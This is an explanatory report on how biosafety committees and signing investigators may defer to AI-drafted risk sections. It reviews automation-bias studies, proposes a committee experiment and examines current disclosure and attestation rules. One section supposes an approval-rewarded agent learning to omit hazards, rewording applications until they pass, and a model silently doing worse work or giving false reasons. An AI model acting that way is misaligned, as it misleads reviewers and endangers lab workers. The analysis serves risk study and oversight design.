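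Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 1.85 events independently, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six. The published version of the study (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) also describes teams and solo performers as equally error-prone. A related simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

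The co-pilot who had sums to do is a reasonable stand-in for a committee member with another job. But the pairs shared a screen and had seconds to react. Committee members can read an application separately over a week or more, and institutions choose them partly for their different expertise. They therefore have a better chance of acting as independent checks, though whether they do so depends on how they prepare.

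Skitka also found that students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions than those with the usual training (2.59 of six against 3.84). Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors, which are the more worrying kind for a committee.

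Review systems depend on accountability, since a PI signs every application, and accountability might reduce automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

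Other evidence is more favourable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability in work with automation cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability improved performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. For a PI, feeling responsible for what the form says may matter more than having signed it.

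### Wrong advice from AI systems

Students in a simulator are in a very different situation from scientists reading a document. Medical trials are a closer comparison because they test professionals on material they know, and some of the trials use advice written by a language model.

The most direct of these is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

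Doctors offered ChatGPT advice that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages, because some doctors didn't look at the advice and half the cases had no planted error.

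However, the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than none, so some of the gap may reflect the help that good advice gave. Separating that help from the harm of wrong advice requires an unaided group, which *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) included. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made a matching error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who never saw it. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

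If those percentages are about right, most of the errors that looked like copying would have happened anyway, because doctors and the AI went wrong on the same cases. When two checkers' errors are correlated in this way, the second catches fewer of the first's mistakes than its accuracy suggests. A committee could miss the same hazard as an AI system without deferring to the system, perhaps because neither has come across the hazard in the published literature.

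Shared difficulty can't explain every result. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images made of dark and light cells. On one type of image, which the simulated AI always got wrong, people working alone were wrong 4% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation were wrong 35% of the time, or 32% if the researchers had warned them that the AI could err. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

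*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, pools five studies and finds that the odds of a wrong reading were roughly five times as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right (odds ratio 4.89, 95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). Expertise gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives more detail on a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These comparisons also lack an unaided group, so they overstate the harm if correct suggestions helped the readers.

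In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 residents read written breast-imaging cases along with risk estimates from a language model. This is closer to a committee member's reading of a proposal than a radiologist's reading of an image is. Residents with more training were much less susceptible to automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), although the sample was too small to estimate the size of this difference precisely. A biosafety committee's specialists may likewise be harder to mislead than its community members.

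*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a real-world trial, provides contrary evidence. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But those doctors, unlike a committee, could check the chatbot's account by examining the patient.

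### Deference, anchoring and distrust

In all the experiments on automation bias, people knew a machine was advising them. A committee may receive an AI-drafted risk section with a scientist's name on it and no mention of AI. Unlike a gauge warning, the text is also an argument for approval, and one-sided arguments can persuade people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. At least three effects could be influencing the committee, and whether the simulator results apply depends on which of them are.

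#### Deference to a known machine

People can defer to a machine only if they know or believe one is involved. A PI who used an AI system knows this, but committee members will be aware of it only if someone discloses it or they guess.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether group discussion helps. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how 93 individuals and 92 small groups, most of three people, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Both had help from COMPAS, a program that several US states have used for this purpose. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

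The groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. Some used its prediction as a starting point and others as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on it less but were no more accurate. COMPAS was right in only 56.7% of the cases prepared for the main task, so following it was not much better than guessing.

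*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. In the study, 22 students working alone and six groups of four solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot, which was wrong on six of them. Groups were less likely than individuals to switch from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one, especially if they had talked before seeing its advice. But the groups that talked first also rejected more correct advice. Their final answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 79% for groups that saw the advice first and 69% for individuals. These differences are too small to tell us much, given that there were only six groups.

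The type of task may explain the disagreement. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove in a chatroom that a stranger will reoffend. Biosafety review involves both kinds of task. A member who thinks of mouse bites only has to mention them for everyone to see the point. But a member who doubts the draft's claim that a vector is very unlikely to recombine has no quick way to show that the claim is wrong, and a divided committee might settle on whatever the draft proposed.

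#### Anchoring on the first list

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgment they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, treats it as separate from automation bias. Anchoring can occur even when readers don't know that a machine was involved, so it could affect a committee that has never heard of Jones's AI system.

The evidence that anchoring happens in groups is more consistent. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (2018) reports three studies in which anchors influenced groups whose members were cooperating. The effect was weaker when groups were held accountable for how they reached their decisions, or when members had a reason to compete. Palombi's 2023 review of this research reports that groups tend to anchor less than individuals. One proposed explanation is that each member's own preference acts as another anchor and offsets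 the first. That protection would be weaker in a committee whose members had all read the same draft before forming a view.

The group studies dealt with numerical decisions, and the closest equivalent on a biosafety form is the proposed containment level. A list of hazards, though not a number, may have a similar influence by setting the topics for discussion. Jones's own five sentences would do this too, so anchoring is not a new problem. AI drafting changes how the list looks. A polished two-page list may give members the impression that someone has already searched thoroughly, while five sentences leave obvious room for additions.

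#### Distrust after disclosure

Readers who know that an AI drafted the proposal may also trust the text too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, who make up much of a typical IBC.

People sometimes accept AI recommendations even when they trust them less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgment rather than on AI.

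There is little evidence beyond anecdotes that committees distrust AI-drafted proposals. Thomas Harter, the IRB chair whose members suspected that AI had written some protocols, told Kusterbeck that a board should ask the team about it, then have them either rewrite the text or disclose where they used AI. Some groups in Natali and colleagues' study rejected correct advice, but this is only weak evidence of distrust. Some distrust could be useful if it prompted members to look for hazards the system had missed, but it would waste time if they spent the meeting discussing who wrote the text.

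### Two checks that rely on each other

The signatory, Jones, is supposed to check an AI-drafted risk section before the committee reads it, so automation bias can affect the review twice. Jones knows that an AI system wrote the text and may defer to it. The committee then sees a qualified scientist's signature and may assume that Jones looked for missing hazards.

Harter described this problem to Kusterbeck without mentioning automation bias, saying that investigators and IRBs "are both relying on each other." In Harter's account, investigators don't worry much about a study's ethics or merit because they expect the IRB to catch errors, while the IRB relies on investigators to make sure the study is scientifically sound. This mutual reliance existed before AI, but it did less damage when investigators had to think about the hazards in order to write about them.

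Agreement between sources can make automation bias worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AI systems. When a team's wrong answer matched one system's advice, the team rejected the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams that started with a correct answer were harder to mislead. The share that gave it up rose to only somewhat over 10%, even when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

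A signed risk section can look like this kind of agreement, with Jones and the text both supporting level 2. If Jones accepted the draft without thinking it through, the section reflects only the AI system's opinion.

#### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of risk sections written by PIs omit a serious hazard. The PI's final check misses 40% of these omissions, and the committee's review misses 40% of those that remain. Then 10% × 40% × 40%, or 1.6%, of applications are approved with the hazard missing.

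Now suppose that AI drafting halves the omissions to 5%, but makes both checks weaker. PIs miss 80% of the omissions because they defer to the draft, and the committee misses 70% because the draft looks complete and carries a signature. The result is 5% × 80% × 70%, or 2.8%. For 1,000 applications:

| Applications with a serious hazard missing | PI drafts | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| In the first draft | 100 | 50 |
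| After the signatory's check | 40 | 40 |
| After the committee's review | 16 | 28 |

The AI system writes much better drafts, but the committee receives as many flawed applications as before and catches fewer of them. With checks this weak, AI drafting does as well as before only if it cuts omissions to about 2.9% of drafts (1.6% divided by 56%, the share of omissions that both checks miss). If omissions stay at 5% of drafts, each check can miss up to about 57% of them before the AI-drafted applications become worse.

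The example assumes that an application lacks at most one serious hazard, that all such hazards matter equally, and that the committee is no more likely to miss an omission because the PI missed it. The last assumption is probably too optimistic, because a hazard the PI misses is likely to be obscure, and a committee would tend to miss it too. If the committee missed 60% of the omissions that reached it in human drafts and 85% of those in AI drafts, the final figures would be 2.4% and 3.4%. AI drafting would still do worse, but the break-even point would rise to about 3.5%.

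Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The share of applications approved with a hazard missing would be 0.8% if AI halved the omissions and everyone checked as carefully as before, but 5.6% if AI did not reduce omissions and the checks weakened as described. In the construction test, ChatGPT missed slightly more types of hazard than the students did between them, which does not support a halving, though newer systems may well do better. The figures of 80% and 70% are also guesses. In the simulator, the rate of missed events rose from 3% to 41%, but those students had an easier task and had to handle a joystick at the same time.

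### How to test a biosafety committee

No known experiment has tested how a biosafety committee reads an AI-drafted application. In these automation bias experiments, the closest thing to a group of professionals at work was a two-person crew of pilots in a simulator, and the doctors in the medical trials made their decisions alone.

A suitable experiment would start with mock applications based on real, approved studies. Experts would work out the hazards from each plan without seeing its risk section. The researchers would then remove one serious hazard from the risk section and insert one inadequate safeguard, so that they could measure both omission and commission errors. Real committees would review the applications under five conditions:

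| Risk section | Stated author | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The hazards a committee finds unaided |
| Written by a scientist | Scientist | Anchoring on an ordinary draft |
| Written by a scientist | AI system | The effect of the label alone |
| AI-drafted | Scientist | The effect of AI text that nobody suspects |
| AI-drafted | AI system | Deference or distrust after disclosure |

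Two of the conditions mislead the committees about who wrote the proposal, so the researchers would need the committees' consent to some deception and have to explain it afterwards. The researchers would also need to record false alarms, because a committee that objected to everything would catch every planted omission.

The unit of analysis would be the committee rather than the member. If AI drafting raised the share of omissions that committees missed from 40% to 70%, as in the worked example, the researchers would need about 42 reviews in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Plous and Herzog's study of animal protocols involved 50 US committees, so researchers could recruit enough committees. Fifty would be enough if each reviewed one application per condition, although detecting a smaller effect would require more reviews.

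An earlier stage could test the PIs who sign the proposals. PIs who know the type of work would receive the plan and an AI draft with a hazard missing, then correct and sign the draft as they would their own. Committees would then review the signed versions. This would measure how often PIs and committees each catch the missing hazard, and show whether committees tend to miss the same hazards as PIs.

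Committees may read more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. To reduce this effect, a committee could agree to receive a mock application during the year without knowing when it will arrive. The researchers should also score what members write down rather than ask them how thoroughly they checked, since the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there.

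## Does it matter what kind of AI system wrote the assessment?

A committee can correct for errors in a risk section more easily if it knows which way the section is biased, and the direction depends partly on how developers trained the system that wrote it. A language model that drafts for a scientist may be biased towards what the scientist hopes to read. An agent that proposes its own experiment, and earns a reward when the work goes ahead, may be biased towards whatever wins approval. A non-agentic system only estimates probabilities and pursues no goals, so in theory it should not be biased in either direction. Any of these systems can still be wrong because it lacks information about the laboratory.

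Scientists already use language models for drafting. Agents that design experiments also exist, although there is no public evidence that anyone rewards them for getting approvals. The non-agentic system is still mostly a design.

### A language model drafting for a scientist

Developers train a language model first to predict human text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Both stages can distort a risk section.

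A model trained to predict text tends to write what applicants usually write. Most risk sections in its training data probably come from approved applications and university templates, so if a proposal describes a lentiviral vector, the model is likely to write a paragraph about gloves and level 2 containment. That paragraph would suit most lentiviral studies but might leave out whatever is unusual about the proposed one.

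Training an AI system on human ratings tends to make its drafts favour what the user wants. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, but that training on human feedback typically makes it so. Their main concern is that advanced systems could escape human control. In a risk section, sycophancy is more likely. For example, the system might justify level 2 because Dr Jones called the study routine.

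The ratings that shaped this model came from people judging its answers, not from biosafety committees. The model therefore has no direct stake in whether the study goes ahead, but Jones does, and the draft may reflect what Jones wants. If Jones instead asks for every way the injections could hurt someone, the same tendency to reflect the user's wishes should produce a longer and more worrying list. The direction of the error depends on the request, which the committee normally doesn't see.

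### An agent rewarded when the work goes ahead

AI systems can now carry out much of the research cycle. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a project from first idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a machine-learning conference workshop. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has tested a system called Albert. One part of Albert explores with laboratory tools, another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, and a third picks the most useful hypothesis to test next.

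ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories, which run the experiment, process the results and start again. If such a laboratory worked with engineered microbes, it would often need approval from a biosafety committee, and the AI system could write the application.

Developers could give an agent a stake in approval without meaning to. Suppose a company trains its agent by scoring it on completed experiments. An application that the committee rejects never leads to a completed experiment, so training favours whatever wording gets applications approved.

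Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent mentions an awkward hazard in half of its applications. The committee approves 60% of the applications that mention the hazard and 90% of those that omit it, because it sees nothing in them to question. The hazard is then missing from 60% of the approved applications. If the company trains the next version to imitate the approved applications, and the committee approves at the same rates, that share rises to 69% after the second round and 77% after the third. This happens without anyone telling the agent to hide anything, and the committee sees only that the applications have become easier to approve.

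Human investigators want approval too, and Jones's career may depend on it. But Jones also knows the people who would get hurt and could lose permission to do research after an accident. An agent has no such reasons to be careful unless its developers add a penalty for accidents. Even then, approvals would come far more often than accidents, so training would teach the agent much more about winning approval than about avoiding harm.

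An agent may also be more persistent than a busy scientist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models built for long tasks can solve difficult problems, but that their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. While using one such model internally, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. If reviewers returned its application with questions, an agent might keep rewording it until a version passed, and every version could be literally true.

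### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A risk section gives reasons for a containment level, and reviewers normally assume that the author chose the level for those reasons. That assumption may be wrong when the author is an AI system.

Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI systems used deception to pursue a goal. These studies do not show that AI systems conceal biological hazards, but they are a reason not to assume that a draft's explanation of its choices describes how the system made them. The concern is greater for an agent that gains from approval than for a model that drafts for Jones and has no direct stake in the outcome.

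A draft could also be poor without looking poor. If a model refuses to write about a pathogen, the PI at least knows to write the section or find another tool. A model that did worse work without saying so would leave the PI with a thin draft that looked finished, and a committee with a single application has nothing to compare it with. Researchers could look for such differences by describing the same experiment to the model once as vaccine development and once as a study of how a virus spreads, then comparing the hazards it lists.

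The gap between a model's stated and actual reasons matters more for its argument for a containment level than for its list of hazards. Reviewers can check whether a listed hazard is real in the usual way, whatever led the model to include it. But if the model settled on level 2 because Jones's request mentioned it, five sound reasons for level 2 are no evidence that the model looked for reasons against it.

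### How Scientist AI would estimate harm

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system with no stake in the outcome. Their design, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them.

The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. A theory scores well if it fits the data and is short. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a proposed experiment, the calculation would be:

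P(harm | plan, data) = sum over all theories of P(harm | plan, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two theories about the vector in protocol 23-02. Under the first, which has a 90% probability, an accidental needle-stick delivers too little vector to do lasting damage, and the study has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming someone. Under the second, which has a 10% probability, a needle-stick can deliver enough, and the chance is 5%. Weighting each chance by the probability of its theory gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. A system that kept only the more probable theory would report 0.1%. Averaging matters most when, as here, an unlikely theory accounts for most of the danger.

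Bengio and colleagues would use these estimates as a guardrail, a check that can block another system's proposed action. The guardrail would first identify the plausible meanings of a safety rule, since words such as "harm" are ambiguous. It would then estimate the probability that the action breaks the rule under at least one of those meanings, and block the action if that probability was above a set threshold.

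They also describe how the system could help design experiments. A separate generator would favour experiments likely to show which theory is right, and people would carry them out. The most informative experiment may be dangerous, so the guardrail would check the generator's proposals. This resembles the division of labour between a PI and an IBC, except that the generator and the guardrail would rely on the same world model. If that model omitted a hazard, the generator could propose a dangerous experiment and the guardrail could pass it.

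### Why its designers expect no stake in approval

The main reason is that the system would be trained to explain a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after it gave an answer would affect its training. It would therefore get no more reward for a low estimate that let Jones's study go ahead than for a high estimate that stopped it.

The training objective also gives each properly posed question a single correct answer, so the system would have no choice between equally good answers with different effects on the world. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next, so it could not pursue a plan across several applications. A theory that contained a hidden agenda would take extra bits to describe, which would lower its probability.

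A harm estimate can change the event it predicts. If a committee sees a high estimate and adds precautions, the harm becomes less likely and the estimate looks wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence. A biosafety committee would ask how likely harm is if the laboratory follows the plan as written and nobody acts on the estimate.

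### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical argument for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the system "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

The 2026 design separates facts from claims in the training data. A measurement can count as a fact, but most text is recorded only as something someone said, and the system must estimate whether it is true. This would be useful in biosafety if the system treated applications the same way. "Jones states that the vector is third generation" would be evidence about the vector, but the system could leave some probability for an older one. That doubt is realistic, because one Michigan State laboratory's written procedure gave the wrong generation.

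The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with a guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many false assurances that all support the same outcome. They also argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

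They illustrate the first point with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so safety depends on 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors would wrongly pass any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share that would wrongly pass all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

One wrong answer may be enough to cause a laboratory accident. With a single safety-critical question, the same arithmetic gives 1 in 100. The theorem does not apply to that kind of error, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among the problems its argument does not cover. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that the system would not systematically favour approval, but it gives no reason to expect that the system would identify a hazard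 such as mouse bites. The lack of systematic bias is still valuable if the alternative is an agent rewarded for approval.

Bengio and colleagues also consider whether the system's stated reasons might differ from its real ones. The estimate would depend directly on the statements in the explanation, and training would penalise an explanation that did not support its conclusion. They acknowledge that this is only a partial answer, because the system could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

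The evidence so far is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method and leave empirical tests of several key assumptions to future work. LawZero's *Research* page lists no results from a working Scientist AI. The 2025 plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term, and these models would probably keep some of the tendencies that the full design should avoid. An institution that bought a "non-agentic" risk estimator soon would most likely get one of these adapted models.

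### What a disinterested system could still get wrong

#### Missing facts about the laboratory

Where Jones left the dose blank, a Scientist AI should average over the possible doses instead of inventing one. That is more honest, but it may not help much. If the chance of harm is 0.1% at a low dose and 3% at a high one, and both doses are equally likely, the average is 1.55%, which is wrong for both versions of the study. The committee would do better to ask Jones which dose the study will use.

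The designers reply that the system would express its uncertainty, and that the guardrail should be cautious when uncertainty is large. But they accept that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

#### Unfamiliar biology

An organism assembled from several sources may behave in ways that no existing theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, because you can never be sure you have found them all. They suggest having the system start with every existing scientific theory, so that it at least considers what people have already proposed. They also expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the best reading of the data, but computing power can't supply results from experiments that nobody has done.

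In principle, the system would report that it was unsure about such an organism. But the 2026 paper acknowledges that the system could make overconfident predictions in previously untested conditions, as established scientific theories have. According to the paper, this should become rarer with training, but these are the conditions in which a committee would most want the estimate.

#### What counts as harm

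The system can estimate the probability of a harm only after someone has defined it. Harm could mean only that a worker becomes seriously ill, or it could include the vector entering a few skin cells without causing symptoms. Bengio and colleagues say that people must decide what counts as harm, and that their own work does not resolve the question. Considering several plausible definitions offers some protection against one that is too narrow. But if the guardrail blocks anything that is harmful under any plausible definition, it might stop a great deal of ordinary research. People also have to choose how probable a harm must be before the guardrail blocks a proposal.

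The safety case assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and acknowledges that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. Biomedical research is often such a situation, because blocking a cancer study can delay a treatment.

#### Who asks the questions

If Jones asks only about needle-sticks, a correct answer won't cover bites. The system's explanations might bring up other hazards, but only if somebody asked a broad enough question. Jones could also reword the plan until the estimate fell below the threshold. A system without memory would give the same answer to the same question, but it would have no record that Jones had already tried nine other wordings. The estimator would have no stake in approval, but the person or agent choosing its questions might.

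#### Deference to a number

A committee might defer more readily to "0.59%" than to two pages of prose, because the figure looks like a measurement and comes with no reasoning to dispute. Nobody has tested this with biosafety committees, but such an effect would be consistent with the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people judged bare answers least accurately.

The designers propose that the system give the statements behind its estimate and let users question any of them in more detail. They concede some predictions would still be hard to interpret fully, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain how. Where an explanation is available, it may be more useful to a committee than the figure. In the example, most of the 0.59% comes from the theory that a needle-stick can deliver a harmful amount of vector, so members would know to ask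 Jones about the dose and the needles.

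## Do disclosure rules and signed attestations make the assessment reliable?

A person still signs the risk section, whatever system drafts it, and rule-makers have mostly tried to prevent bad self-assessments by attaching consequences to that signature. In an attestation, the signer states that a description or classification is true and faces penalties if it is false. Some review boards have also begun to ask applicants whether they used AI. Attestation gives PIs a reason to be honest and careful, and disclosure lets reviewers know where the text came from, but errors that the PI can't see may remain despite both.

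### The July 2026 policy

The strictest recent example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, changing which species or cells it can infect, and weakening a vaccine's protection against it. Earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb explains, so a PI could start by looking up the microbe. Under the new policy, someone has to predict what the experiment might produce.

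Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator (PI) must make the first judgment about whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to that judgment in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that the PI classified the work correctly.

If the PI thinks the work may fall under the definition, an institutional review entity carries out an initial risk-benefit analysis "in conjunction with" the PI. This entity is a new local committee of at least five life scientists, separate from the IBC, although institutions are encouraged to include IBC members. If an agency is considering funding the project, the committee and the PI also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent federal body then reviews the project, normally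 within 90 days, and recommends whether the agency should fund it.

Suppose Dr Jones sought federal money for protocol 23-02, the mock application to inject mice with a lentiviral vector. Laboratories usually give these vectors another virus's surface protein, which changes the cells they can enter, one of the seven outcomes. But the vector can't reproduce, so it is very unlikely to harm society, and Jones would almost certainly attest that the policy's restrictions do not apply. That is probably right, but Jones has to judge the consequences and can't simply look up the answer.

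Other cases will be harder because the policy covers outcomes that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two honest PIs could disagree about which outcomes qualify. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording could complicate the rules.

### How much still depends on the PI

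The policy adds several people who could correct a PI's classification, but most of them start from what the PI has written.

| Step | Who acts | How it depends on the PI |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | PI | Entirely |
| Certification | Institution | Heavily, unless the institution makes its own checks |
| Risk-benefit assessment | Local review entity and PI | Normally begins when the PI flags the work, and the PI helps write it |
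| Search for unflagged research | Funding agency | Does not need a flag, but starts from the PI's proposal |
| Federal review | Independent body | Uses the assessment that the PI helped write, but can request more |
| Audit of "no" answers | Independent body | Does not need a flag; the method is undecided |

Certification could easily become a formality. The same official must certify every application for federal funding. At an institution that submits 1,000 applications a year, an official who worked 250 eight-hour days and did nothing else would have two hours for each. That is enough time to ask a PI some questions, but much less than the five and a half hours estimated earlier for fully checking one AI-drafted risk section.

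The phrase "in conjunction with" also weakens the local assessment. Members of the review entity can't have a conflict of interest, yet the PI, who wants the project to go ahead, helps write the document. The PI is involved for a practical reason, since only the PI's team knows the plan in detail. But the policy doesn't require the members to write down their own view first, whereas NIH's biosafety rules require an IBC to make an independent assessment of containment. If the PI arrives with an AI draft, the members may spend their time editing it, and the federal body will then base its review largely on the edited version.

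Two steps can catch a project that the PI didn't flag. Funding agencies must look for dangerous research that PIs and institutions failed to identify, but an agency that reads only the proposal can't find what the proposal leaves out. The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations (the "no" answers) each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. Auditors could find an omission by checking laboratory records or the organisms' sequences, but probably not by rereading an AI-drafted application.

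### What applied by December 2026

Most of this process was not yet running. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the federal body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Another clause gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, for their own implementation guidance, and institutions have until the same date to create their review entities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released with the policy, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described those projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance.

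The policy refers to AI only as a subject of research or a research tool. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House office will convene a group to follow developments involving both AI and biology. A scientist may use computer models to design a new virus without breaking the funding ban, unless the work involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the virus, so an experiment conceived by AI gets no exemption. But the policy has no rule about an AI system writing the risk-benefit assessment or the reasoning behind the PI's attestation.

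Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, an authorised representative of each institution would sign an assurance that the institution will comply, and NIH would approve the assurance for four years at a time. This could make it easier to hold an institution responsible for weak procedures, but it would give a committee no information about whether a particular risk section is right.

### Rules on AI-written applications

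The best-known US rule on AI drafting is NIH's notice NOT-OD-25-132, *Supporting fairness and originality in NIH research applications*, issued in July 2025, which covers grant applications submitted since 25 September of that year. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH won't treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any of its sections. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it may refer the case for a research misconduct investigation. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. The same guidance limits each principal investigator to six applications a year.

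The rule is about originality, so it could prohibit an excellent AI-drafted section while allowing a careless one written by a person. It also covers grant applications rather than biosafety forms, so it doesn't directly govern how an IBC handles an AI-drafted risk section. It could still discourage disclosure, because scientists reuse text. If Jones tells the IBC that an AI system wrote three paragraphs that also appear in the grant application, Jones has created evidence for a misconduct case.

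At the other extreme, Ohio University places no limit on the use of AI in IRB applications, apart from its information security standards. It encourages researchers to disclose their use of AI and recommends that they verify the output. Reviewers apply the same criteria whether a person or an AI wrote the application. The guidance also warns that AI-written applications may take longer to approve, because incorrect or inconsistent answers lead to more requests for revision. That gives researchers a reason to fix the faults reviewers can see, but a hazard left out of the application causes no delay if nobody notices the omission.

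Other boards fall between these two. Kusterbeck reports that some IRBs already have policies on AI, some are writing them and some haven't considered the matter. The form at Emplify Health-Gundersen, for instance, now asks about AI use. All these rules cover human-subjects research, and an IBC may well need different ones.

At the start of 2026, British animal research had no clear rules on using AI in licence applications either. *Generative AI in animals in science* (Robinson, 2026) is a letter sent on 27 February to the minister Lord Hanson on behalf of the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government. Nobody knows whether applicants are using AI, but the committee thinks it very likely that some are, and expects more to do so with or without rules. It therefore asked the minister to assess the risks and opportunities fully and to produce clear guidance for applicants and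 reviewers.

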